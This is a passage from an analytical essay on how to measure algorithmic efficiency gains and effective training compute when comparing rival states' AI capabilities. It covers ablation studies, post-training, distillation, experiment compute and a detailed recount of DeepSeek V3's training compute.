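They class only the first three, FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary encoding, as compute-independent. FlashAttention reorganises how a chip moves data in and out of memory. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes without reducing the number of operations, so its benefit belongs in a count of hardware use and not in the multiplier. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding helped at both sizes, which supports the claim that a developer short of chips can still make progress. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model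 roughly doubled in size, so "compute-independent" is much less accurate as a description of how much these methods help than of whether they help.

The last two rows show the opposite trend. Both methods change attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer relates each token to the others, and both went from clearly harmful to roughly neutral. The exact figures are doubtful. At the larger size, the model with sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the plain model after the same number of steps. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, that should give a multiplier above 1 instead of 0.96. They also tested only two sizes and stopped every run after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to converge.

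They put the Transformer in the compute-dependent group, with a multiplier of 20× to 50×. That figure comes from the translation results in the original 2017 paper, where the base Transformer needed 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the best single rival needed 7.7 × 10¹⁹. Gundlach and colleagues measured a broadly compatible 29× at their harder threshold, though they used a different task and much smaller models.

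In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson summarises the team's conclusion that the improvements that matter most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a state with fewer chips gets less out of the scale-dependent methods that others publish and is also less likely to discover new ones.

### How the reference method sets the growth rate

Scale dependence also makes the multiplier's growth rate depend on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern Transformer with mixture of experts every year, changing only the amount of compute, which grows as fast as it does in the largest training runs. The developer's multiplier grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, because the gap between the two designs widens with scale, but stays at 2× when measured against an ordinary Transformer without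 mixture of experts.

Both rates are correct, but they measure progress against different reference methods. If the developer's training compute grew at 4.2× a year, the frontier rate given by Gundlach and colleagues, its effective compute would grow by about 6.8× a year with the LSTM as the reference and by 4.2× with the ordinary Transformer, for the same models. Under an agreement that named an old reference method, a laboratory would therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress even if it had invented nothing.

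Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this result to argue that the well-known eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and never improved their methods again, and the Transformer's advantage was ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. On his reading, the statistical method would show an extra tenfold of algorithmic progress by 2025, although the algorithms had not changed after the switch.

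One reader of his post doubted that the method would go wrong in this way, because the data after 2018 include models trained at different dates and scales. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a regression should in principle find no progress. The reader added that compute and date are so closely correlated in the data that the results are very noisy. Ho and colleagues had fitted three variants that let the scaling exponents differ, including over time, but selected none of them. According to Byrnes, Ho has since accepted the main point about scale dependence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with some minor criticisms.

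### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year, not counting the Transformer or the corrected balance between model size and data. His figure covers architectures, optimizers and similar changes, but not data, longer context windows or reasoning. He says he is not an expert and has never trained a language model. He relies heavily on the work of Gundlach and colleagues and makes rough allowances for what they did not test.

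Byrnes also questions Amodei's guess that efficiency improves about 4× a year. He suspects that part of this is double-counting, because Amodei includes gains in how well software uses the chips. Suppose a company's chips achieve 60 percent of their rated speed in a training run. The company buys more chips, and communication problems among them lower the figure to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring it back to 60. They could call this a 1.5× gain in efficiency, but an outsider who has already counted the additional chips at 60 percent would count the gain twice by including it in the multiplier. The same problem arises when engineers adapt their software to a new chip that is faster with less precise numbers.

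Figures collected by a commenter fit this account. A training run on a single chip reached 30 percent of the rated speed in 2019, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38 to 43 percent on 16,000 chips in 2024. Engineers have worked hard to keep ever larger clusters busy, but the percentage has hardly changed. Other readers objected that Amodei was guessing at the current yearly improvement and had not claimed 4× for every past year. Byrnes still thinks Amodei's claim implies at least 3,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible.

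As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that reproduces GPT-2's performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of roughly 600-fold. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6×, better learning algorithms for 5×, better use of the hardware for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Only algorithms and data belong in an efficiency multiplier, and together they make 40×, or about 1.7× a year. Byrnes guessed the split to fit the total, so it shows that his account is possible but doesn't confirm it.

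### Data or model design

Ablations that compare models by loss are poorly suited to comparing training datasets, because the loss on one text reveals little about a model trained to predict another. Experimenters who published a grid of training runs in September 2026 avoided this problem by testing what the finished models could do. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public training recipe (that year's choices of architecture, optimizer and settings) and one public dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipes and datasets, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

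At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a multiplier of 12.0×, and replacing the recipe gave 3.7×. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49× to 1.65×. This is well below the standard statistical estimate of 3× a year, and further below the 16× to 60× that MIRI derived for catch-up progress.

Again, the separate gains do not multiply to the overall gain. A rate of 1.57× a year for six years comes to about 15×, but the gains from the two kinds of improvement, 12.0× and 3.7×, multiply to 44×. The experimenters consider the two kinds largely independent because adding a separate effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. But effects that add up in a score need not multiply in compute, and an estimate of effective compute would use the compute figures.

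If the split held at larger scales, comparisons between states should treat the multiplier differently. All the datasets in the grid are public, so rivals who both download them get the same gain, which cancels out of the ratio between them. A difference would have to come from data that one side keeps to itself, such as material written by paid experts, and the experimenters did not test that.

The gain from data may shrink as models grow. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from careful filtering, while a large one needs a great deal of text and can absorb text of mixed quality. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, no filtering is best. Gundlach and colleagues report on a larger comparison, at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. Its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

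The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The Pile, a newer dataset that includes legal opinions, patents, computer code and medical papers, did much worse in the grid than the older OpenWebText. The ten benchmarks consist mainly of questions in ordinary English, so knowledge of patents does little to raise a model's score. The datasets would probably have ranked differently on a programming test.

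An experimenter sometimes cannot tell whether a gain came from data or methods. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, a commenter compared three families of models on a single benchmark of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter took this as evidence of a large gain that did not come from synthetic data or distillation. Byrnes pointed out that DeepMind had about 2.1 terabytes of text from books, compared with roughly 0.1 terabytes in the public dataset that the other two used. Either better data or better methods could explain the result, and only someone with access to DeepMind's data and code could run the experiment to find out which.

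### Tuning and extrapolation

An ablation is fair only if the experimenter tunes the old method as carefully as the new one. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) examined claims that newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned ten optimizers thoroughly and compared them at four model sizes. The best of the newer ones were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Much of the claimed advantage had come from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW, and the rest shrank as models grew. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, therefore recommends that researchers report how many settings they tried for each method and whether every method had the same tuning budget.

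The same problem affects the LSTM, on which most of the 3,360× depends. Gundlach and colleagues found that switching off dropout, a standard technique for small datasets, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. They searched for a good learning rate in the same way for LSTMs and Transformers, but engineers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and there is little published work on scaling LSTMs. They accept that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. In that case, part of the measured progress would only reflect how little work has gone into tuning LSTMs.

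Small errors in the slope matter because the extrapolation is so long. By the usual rule of thumb, the study's largest Transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The study puts the 2023 frontier budget at around 10²² FLOP, roughly 50,000 times as much. It also tested making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent smaller or larger. With the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When the slope varied and the measured losses could shift too, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The claim that two inventions account for most of the measured gain held in all these variations, and it is better supported than any particular total.

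Even the multiplier for a single component, such as mixture of experts, can be very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant 2×, taken from earlier papers, because the design is hard to test in small models. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7× to 11×. Forethought cites two other papers, which estimate 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and both find that the advantage grows with compute. If so, the developer who repeats the same method every year would show progress against an ordinary Transformer too.

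Small runs also provide little evidence about improvements whose main purpose is to make large runs possible. Some of the components that barely reduced the FLOP count in the ablations make training more stable, and an unstable large run can waste a lot of compute. Others allow longer texts or let thousands of chips work together. Such methods have almost nothing to improve in an experiment with a few million parameters and sequences of 128 tokens, the length Gundlach and colleagues used.

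The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues also stop at methods from 2023. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed many later techniques from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that nobody had ablated in this way. A co-author of the paper replied that they consider these techniques important but had set out only to explain the 2012–2023 estimate. For two rival states, the relevant methods would be newer still and mostly secret, and neither state could run ablations on the other's methods.

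## Compute that a count of training runs leaves out

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token covers only pretraining, the first large training run on text. Developers also use compute to train the model further, generate answers with the finished model, run other models whose outputs they train on, and conduct experiments. Any of these uses can be large enough to change a comparison between two states.

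### Post-training

After pretraining, a developer trains the model further to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the gains from such techniques as a multiplier on training compute. They also included techniques that only change how people use the finished model. They relied on published results rather than running experiments, so many of their figures are lower bounds. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20×.

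| Technique | Gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | over 20× on facts, maths and dates | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Picking the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a maths test | about 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10× on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |
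| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Most of the techniques were worth more than a 5× increase in training compute, and many were worth more than 20×. But the gains were often specific to one kind of task, whereas more pretraining tends to help with everything. Two states with identical pretraining runs could therefore differ widely in performance on one task and perform equally well on another.

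Reasoning models are a more general case. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably built from. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several models and tests the gain was around 10×, ranging from 1× to 100×, and about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no gain. They think the reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more compute to train than GPT-4o, so an inspector who counted every operation in training would still have missed nearly all of the improvement.

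Post-training used little compute at first because developers had only begun to scale it, and its share of compute now varies widely. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team uses about 5 percent as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and that Google probably used less than 5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, a count of pretraining runs would have shown no progress at OpenAI for 18 months. The software company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's company blog post *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever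 led to good results.

Xiaomi has published enough to roughly compare what it spent on reinforcement learning and pretraining. Its technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), gives the cost of reinforcement learning for its larger model as $2.6 million. During that training, the model's score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 58.4 to 72.6. The model has 42 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token) and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which required about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives plausible ranges for chip prices and utilisation at two other Chinese developers. At those rates, Xiaomi's pretraining would have cost between $9 million and $43 million, and reinforcement learning between 6 and 29 percent as much.

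Negotiators could not just add a standard percentage for post-training, because the best share seems to depend on the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, a 2026 study of small models, found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 percent at 50 million parameters to 28 percent at 680 million. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which is mainly theoretical, the best share rises with the budget and then falls again. Neither result is strong evidence about models a thousand times larger.

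It also matters whether compute is counted in FLOP or in chip-hours. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and then learns from them. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) counts two operations per parameter for each token generated and six for each token trained on, so generating should take about a quarter of the FLOP. In Xiaomi's budget, generating took 43.8 percent of the cost, about the same as training, and grading the answers took the remaining 12.7 percent. Generating probably takes a larger share of the cost than of the FLOP because it leaves much of a chip's capacity idle. A count in chip-hours would therefore give post-training more weight than a count in FLOP. Anyone counting chip-hours would also have to separate chips that generate answers for training from chips that serve customers, although both do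 much the same work.

### Longer answers in place of a larger training run

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better when it writes more. A developer can therefore improve results by training a stronger model or by letting a weaker one write more steps for each question.

Ho and Berg measured this trade with two of Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. The total gain was again around 10×. Epoch AI attributes about half of it to the extra training and half to "extended thinking", a setting that makes the newer model's answers 10 to 20 times longer. Half of a tenfold gain on a logarithmic scale is a factor of about 3, so in this case writing 10 to 20 times as many tokens raised scores as much as tripling the training compute. The split probably overstates the effect of the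 training, because the newer model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off.

Lengthening a model's answers takes less compute than expanding its training only if people ask few enough questions. Suppose State A and State B each have a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. State A triples its training compute, adding 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. State B lengthens its answers from 1,000 tokens to 20,000. At two operations per parameter per token, each answer then uses an extra 3.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so State B's total reaches State A's only after about 3 billion answers. This calculation ignores that a larger training run usually produces a larger model, whose answers also use more compute. A weapons laboratory might never ask 3 billion questions, but a state that wanted AI throughout its economy would exceed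 that number.

State A has a threefold lead in training compute in both cases. Counting only training compute therefore understates both what State B can do on a small number of hard problems and the compute it needs to do the same work at scale.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek acknowledges that its model typically has to write more tokens to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. It also attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to fewer total training FLOP. Writing more tokens helps a model work through a problem but can't supply facts it never learned.

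The burden on the state with the weaker model may not last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that using more compute on answers often seems more efficient than further training, at least for tasks the model can solve at all. But the price of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so the long answers that strain State B's chips this year may be manageable next year, though State A may have moved to harder problems by then.

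### Distillation and the teacher's compute

A distilled model, or student, can need only a small training run because it learns to imitate a model that has already been trained, its teacher. A count that includes only the student's run omits the teacher's compute and makes the student's developer look more efficient than it is.

The standard example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, used BERT as the teacher for a model 40 percent smaller that kept 97 percent of its score on a set of language tests (77.0 against 79.5). They trained DistilBERT for about 90 hours on eight chips, or 720 chip-hours, which is 3 percent of the chip-hours used to train a different model, RoBERTa, for a day on 1,024 chips. Many summaries instead give the 3 percent as a share of BERT's training compute,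 which the paper does not support, and Epoch AI has cited it as a saving of thirty to forty times.

Figures in *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) allow a fairer comparison. The paper's version of the base BERT model took 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Its small BERT took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over four days on a single V100, the kind of chip Sanh and colleagues used. At that rate, DistilBERT's 720 chip-hours come to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 16 percent of the teacher's compute. The true share may well be higher, since larger models tend to use more of a chip's capacity.

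| What the count includes | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|
| Student only | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Teacher only | 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Teacher and student | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Although the student by itself seems to offer nearly the same performance for a sixth of the compute, anyone starting from nothing would need both runs, which together use more compute than the teacher's alone. Clark and colleagues make the same objection to distilled models in general. Sanh and colleagues also built DistilBERT from every second layer of BERT, so it started with part of BERT's training. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its average score by 3.7 points.

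In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) worked out when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary training, counting the compute used for the teacher. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a developer has to train a teacher to produce a single student, ordinary training is better. Distillation is better if the teacher already exists or has other uses, but only up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size.

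A count of training runs also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Suppose the model that writes the text (the teacher) has ten times as many parameters as the model trained on it (the student). For each student parameter, the teacher uses 20 operations to write a token, and training the student on that token uses 6. Writing the text therefore takes 77 percent of the combined compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

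Some developers distill new models from other models of their own. DeepSeek gave its V3 model reasoning skills by distilling its R1 series. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours to post-training and does not list the compute used to train R1.

### Why distillation helps a follower more than a leader

A follower can distil from any stronger model it has access to, but the leader has no stronger model to learn from. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that distillation is the main reason the price of a given quality of answer falls about threefold a year. Each time the largest models improve, developers distil them into small models, which then match the quality of older large ones. On this account, the fall in price depends on the largest models continuing to improve. A state that measured its rival's multiplier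 by how little compute the rival needed to reproduce last year's best model would therefore overestimate how far the rival could go alone.

Experiments by Busbridge and colleagues support the idea that distillation has a limit. With enough data or compute, it cannot reach a lower loss than ordinary training. Some students in the study did better than their teachers, so the teacher isn't a strict ceiling. But past a certain point, improving the teacher made a small student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well. These results apply only loosely to a laboratory that copies a rival's model from outside. Each student in the study received the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, whereas a laboratory with an ordinary customer's access may see only the words.

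### When the teacher belongs to the rival

Accounting for compute becomes a diplomatic problem if a laboratory in one state trains on the outputs of a rival state's model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of doing this. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic claims that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than either of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

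The evidence available to outsiders is weak. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax devotes an unusually large share of its research spending to final training runs, as one would expect of a company that learns from others instead of running its own experiments. But it could also have learned from publications and rumours. They also mention that GLM-5, a model from another Chinese company, Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude in tests by the company Andon Labs. They give this little weight because the web now contains much text written by Claude and other models, and GLM-5 could have learned to do this from that text.

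Even if the figure of 13 million exchanges is correct, we can't tell from it how much compute MiniMax saved. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text on which Xiaomi pretrained its larger model. That is far too little to replace pretraining, though it could be plenty for post-training. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations improved it as much as about 10× more training compute would have, while using only 2.5 percent of the original training compute.

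Suppose State A trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a laboratory in State B nearly matches it with 10²⁵ FLOP by training on that model's outputs. Adding State A's compute to State B's total would give State B 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than State A, which is absurd. Counting only State B's own run gives a raw figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the quality of its model implies a multiplier of about 10 relative to State A's methods. The product, 10²⁶, describes State B's current model fairly well, but it is a poor measure of what State B could build if State A stopped selling access to its models or stopped releasing better ones.

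The two governments would have to decide whether to measure present strength or independent capacity. The source of a model's abilities is irrelevant to present strength. To measure independent capacity, they would need a multiplier measured without help from foreign models, and State B's laboratory would have to disclose where its training data came from. It would have little reason to do so, particularly if it had broken a contract to get the data. State A could also lower State B's multiplier by restricting access to its models.

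### Experiments

Before a final training run, a developer tries out ideas in smaller runs, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how much of the spending on research compute goes to the final training runs of released models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai published their total spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the two companies' final runs from estimates of each model's FLOP.

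| Developer | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

These estimates are quite uncertain. About 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls to about 12 percent, although that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models. The estimates also measure spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

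The comparison depends heavily on which compute is counted. OpenAI spent about 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute overall. For Z.ai, the ratios are about 18 and 23. Counting only final runs would therefore make both Chinese companies look closer to OpenAI than they are in overall research spending, especially MiniMax.

A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders. MiniMax's high share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

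Adding experiments to a state's effective compute would count the same research twice, though. Laboratories use experiments to find better methods, and the efficiency multiplier already includes the methods that worked. If last year's experiments were added to this year's training compute, the sum would then be multiplied by the efficiency gain those experiments produced. Compute used for experiments is more useful as a separate figure, which indicates how fast the multiplier might grow. It is an imperfect indicator between rivals, since a method that State A uses a lot of compute to find may reach State B in a published paper.

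## How much compute DeepSeek V3 used and how it compares

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the leading American models on many tests. By DeepSeek's figures, training it took less than a tenth of the compute Meta had used for its largest model five months earlier. Many commentators concluded that a Chinese laboratory had become far more efficient than its American rivals. V3 is a good case for testing that conclusion because DeepSeek published the model and described its training in unusual detail.

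### Rebuilding the count

V3 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only part of the model. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The rule of thumb then gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The formula includes only the active parameters because the model doesn't use the others to process a given token. Including all 671 billion would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the correct figure.

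The rule of thumb also leaves out part of the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the full amount at 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens. That comes to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over the whole training set. Another common convention gives 4.1 × 10²⁴ because it counts the attention between every pair of tokens, although a model predicting the next token uses only the earlier ones.

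Chip-hours are another way to check these figures. DeepSeek declared 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, including 2.664 million for pretraining. Zhao and colleagues report that a cluster of 2,048 H800s processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which almost exactly matches the declared pretraining figure. DeepSeek supplied all the data, so the match shows only that its account is internally consistent.

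Outsiders who estimate compute from chip-hours alone have to guess how fast the chips ran. A commenter in *artemium's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, assumed that an H800 can perform up to 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and that DeepSeek achieved 40 percent of this, which implies a total of 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's chips actually averaged 385 trillion operations per second, or about 27 percent of the maximum the commenter assumed.

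| Method of counting | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Rule of thumb, active parameters only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek's cost per token, with attention | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The same, counting attention between all pairs of tokens | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours at the commenter's assumed speed | 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The first three rows describe the same run and differ by about a quarter only because they use different conventions. The comparisons below use the rule of thumb because it applies in the same way to other models.

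### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million. The technical report states that this figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and the ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

As the figure spread, people stopped mentioning the exclusion. *DeepSeek v3*, a post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, concluded that a frontier-class model, at least by the standard of 2024, could now be trained for less than $6 million. That is true for a developer who already knows the training method and gets it right the first time. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, liken the figure to the price of a single part in a product's bill of materials. They note that latent attention,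 one of DeepSeek's main inventions, took a team several months to develop.

Amodei rejects the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what cost American companies billions, because training Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost only a few tens of millions of dollars. The billions cover all of the companies' spending, including research, staff and chips for later models. Dollars are also a poor substitute for FLOP when comparing states. If DeepSeek had assumed a rent of $4 an hour for each GPU instead of $2, V3's estimated cost would have doubled with no change in the compute.

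### Where the savings came from

DeepSeek's engineers made many changes at once, and only some of them reduce the number of operations. The others let the chips work faster or store less data, so they don't count toward the efficiency multiplier.

| Technique | Main effect | Part of the efficiency multiplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Lowers FLOP per token | Yes |
| Latent attention | Saves memory when the model answers | Hardly |
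| 8-bit arithmetic | Saves memory and raises chip speed | No |
| Multi-token prediction | Better performance from the same text; faster answers | Partly |
| Communication scheduling | Raises chip use | No |

Most of the reduction in FLOP comes from the mixture of experts. In most of its layers, V3 has 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to eight of them. One more expert handles every token. V3 has about nine times as many parameters as Qwen-72B, a dense Chinese model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). Yet V3 needs only 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 394 billion for Qwen-72B. The drawback is that the chips have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory, even though most are not used for any given token.

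Latent attention reduces the memory needed to run the model. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. DeepSeek's method compresses these results to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 would need about 7 gigabytes and Llama about 52. DeepSeek can therefore serve more users with each chip, but the method does little to reduce the FLOP needed for training.

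Large models usually represent numbers with 16 bits during training. DeepSeek used 8 bits for much of the arithmetic, which halves the memory each of those numbers needs and in theory lets the chip perform twice as many operations per second. In tests on two earlier models, with 16 and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found a loss of accuracy below 0.25 percent. They know of no earlier open model of this size that used the technique, but Patel and colleagues report that leading American laboratories had been using it for some time.

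Eight-bit arithmetic also complicates a FLOP count. An 8-bit multiplication counts as one operation, just like a 16-bit multiplication, although the chip can finish it in half the time. An H800 therefore has two rated speeds, one for each format, and an agreement that limited chips by speed would need to specify which speed applied.

Multi-token prediction adds a small layer that is trained to predict the token after the next one. This slightly increases the FLOP per training token, but the model learns more from the text, so it can need less compute to reach a given performance. When the trained model generates an answer, the extra layer drafts a token for the main model to check. Zhao and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of these drafts are correct, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

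The last group of techniques compensates for the H800's slow links between chips. To comply with American export rules, Nvidia had cut the speed of the links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. Slow links badly hamper a mixture of experts, because the chips constantly send tokens to one another's experts. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that a chip computes on one batch of tokens while another batch is in transit. They also changed the model itself so that the router sends each token to experts on no more than four servers, and the token crosses the slower network between servers only once for each of them.

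Even with these measures, up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication instead of arithmetic during training, and the chips were idle for about 2 seconds of every 20-second training step.

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and roughly 11 times as many FLOP. By the rule of thumb, both companies averaged between 320 and 350 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek had the advantage of 8-bit arithmetic but had slower links between chips, while Meta had to keep 16,000 chips busy at once. DeepSeek therefore did not get noticeably more work out of each chip-hour than Meta, and V3 took fewer chip-hours because its training required fewer operations.

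### Whether V3 was ahead of trend

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 11.5 times V3's compute. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 6 times V3's. The other figures in the table are calculated from these ratios, the release dates and three of the yearly rates from the statistical studies.

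| Earlier model | Months before V3 | Compute relative to V3 | Predicted at 3× a year | Predicted at 10× a year | Predicted at 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5 | 11.5× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 5.5× |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 6× | 6.8× | 56× | about 1,300× |

Measured against Llama, V3 was far ahead of even the fastest of the three trends. If the whole difference came from five months of progress, efficiency would have been improving about 350-fold a year. Measured against GPT-4, the same training run was slightly behind the slowest trend, implying a 2.8-fold improvement a year.

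The two comparisons conflict because Meta used nearly twice as much compute as OpenAI had used 16 months earlier. Meta's researchers knew about mixture of experts but chose a dense model "to maximize training stability". V3's mixture-of-experts design was not new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces it to Google's translation system GShard in 2020 and to the language model Mixtral in January 2024, the month DeepSeek published its own version. Much of V3's advantage over Llama reflects Meta's cautious choice, so it does not show how fast the field was moving.

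V3 and Llama trained on nearly the same number of tokens, so almost all of the 11.5× difference in compute comes from the number of parameters active per token. It is hard to say how much of the difference mixture of experts accounts for. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it makes training 7× to 11× more efficient, which would account for most or nearly all of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×, which would leave a factor of almost 6 for better data, post-training and everything else.

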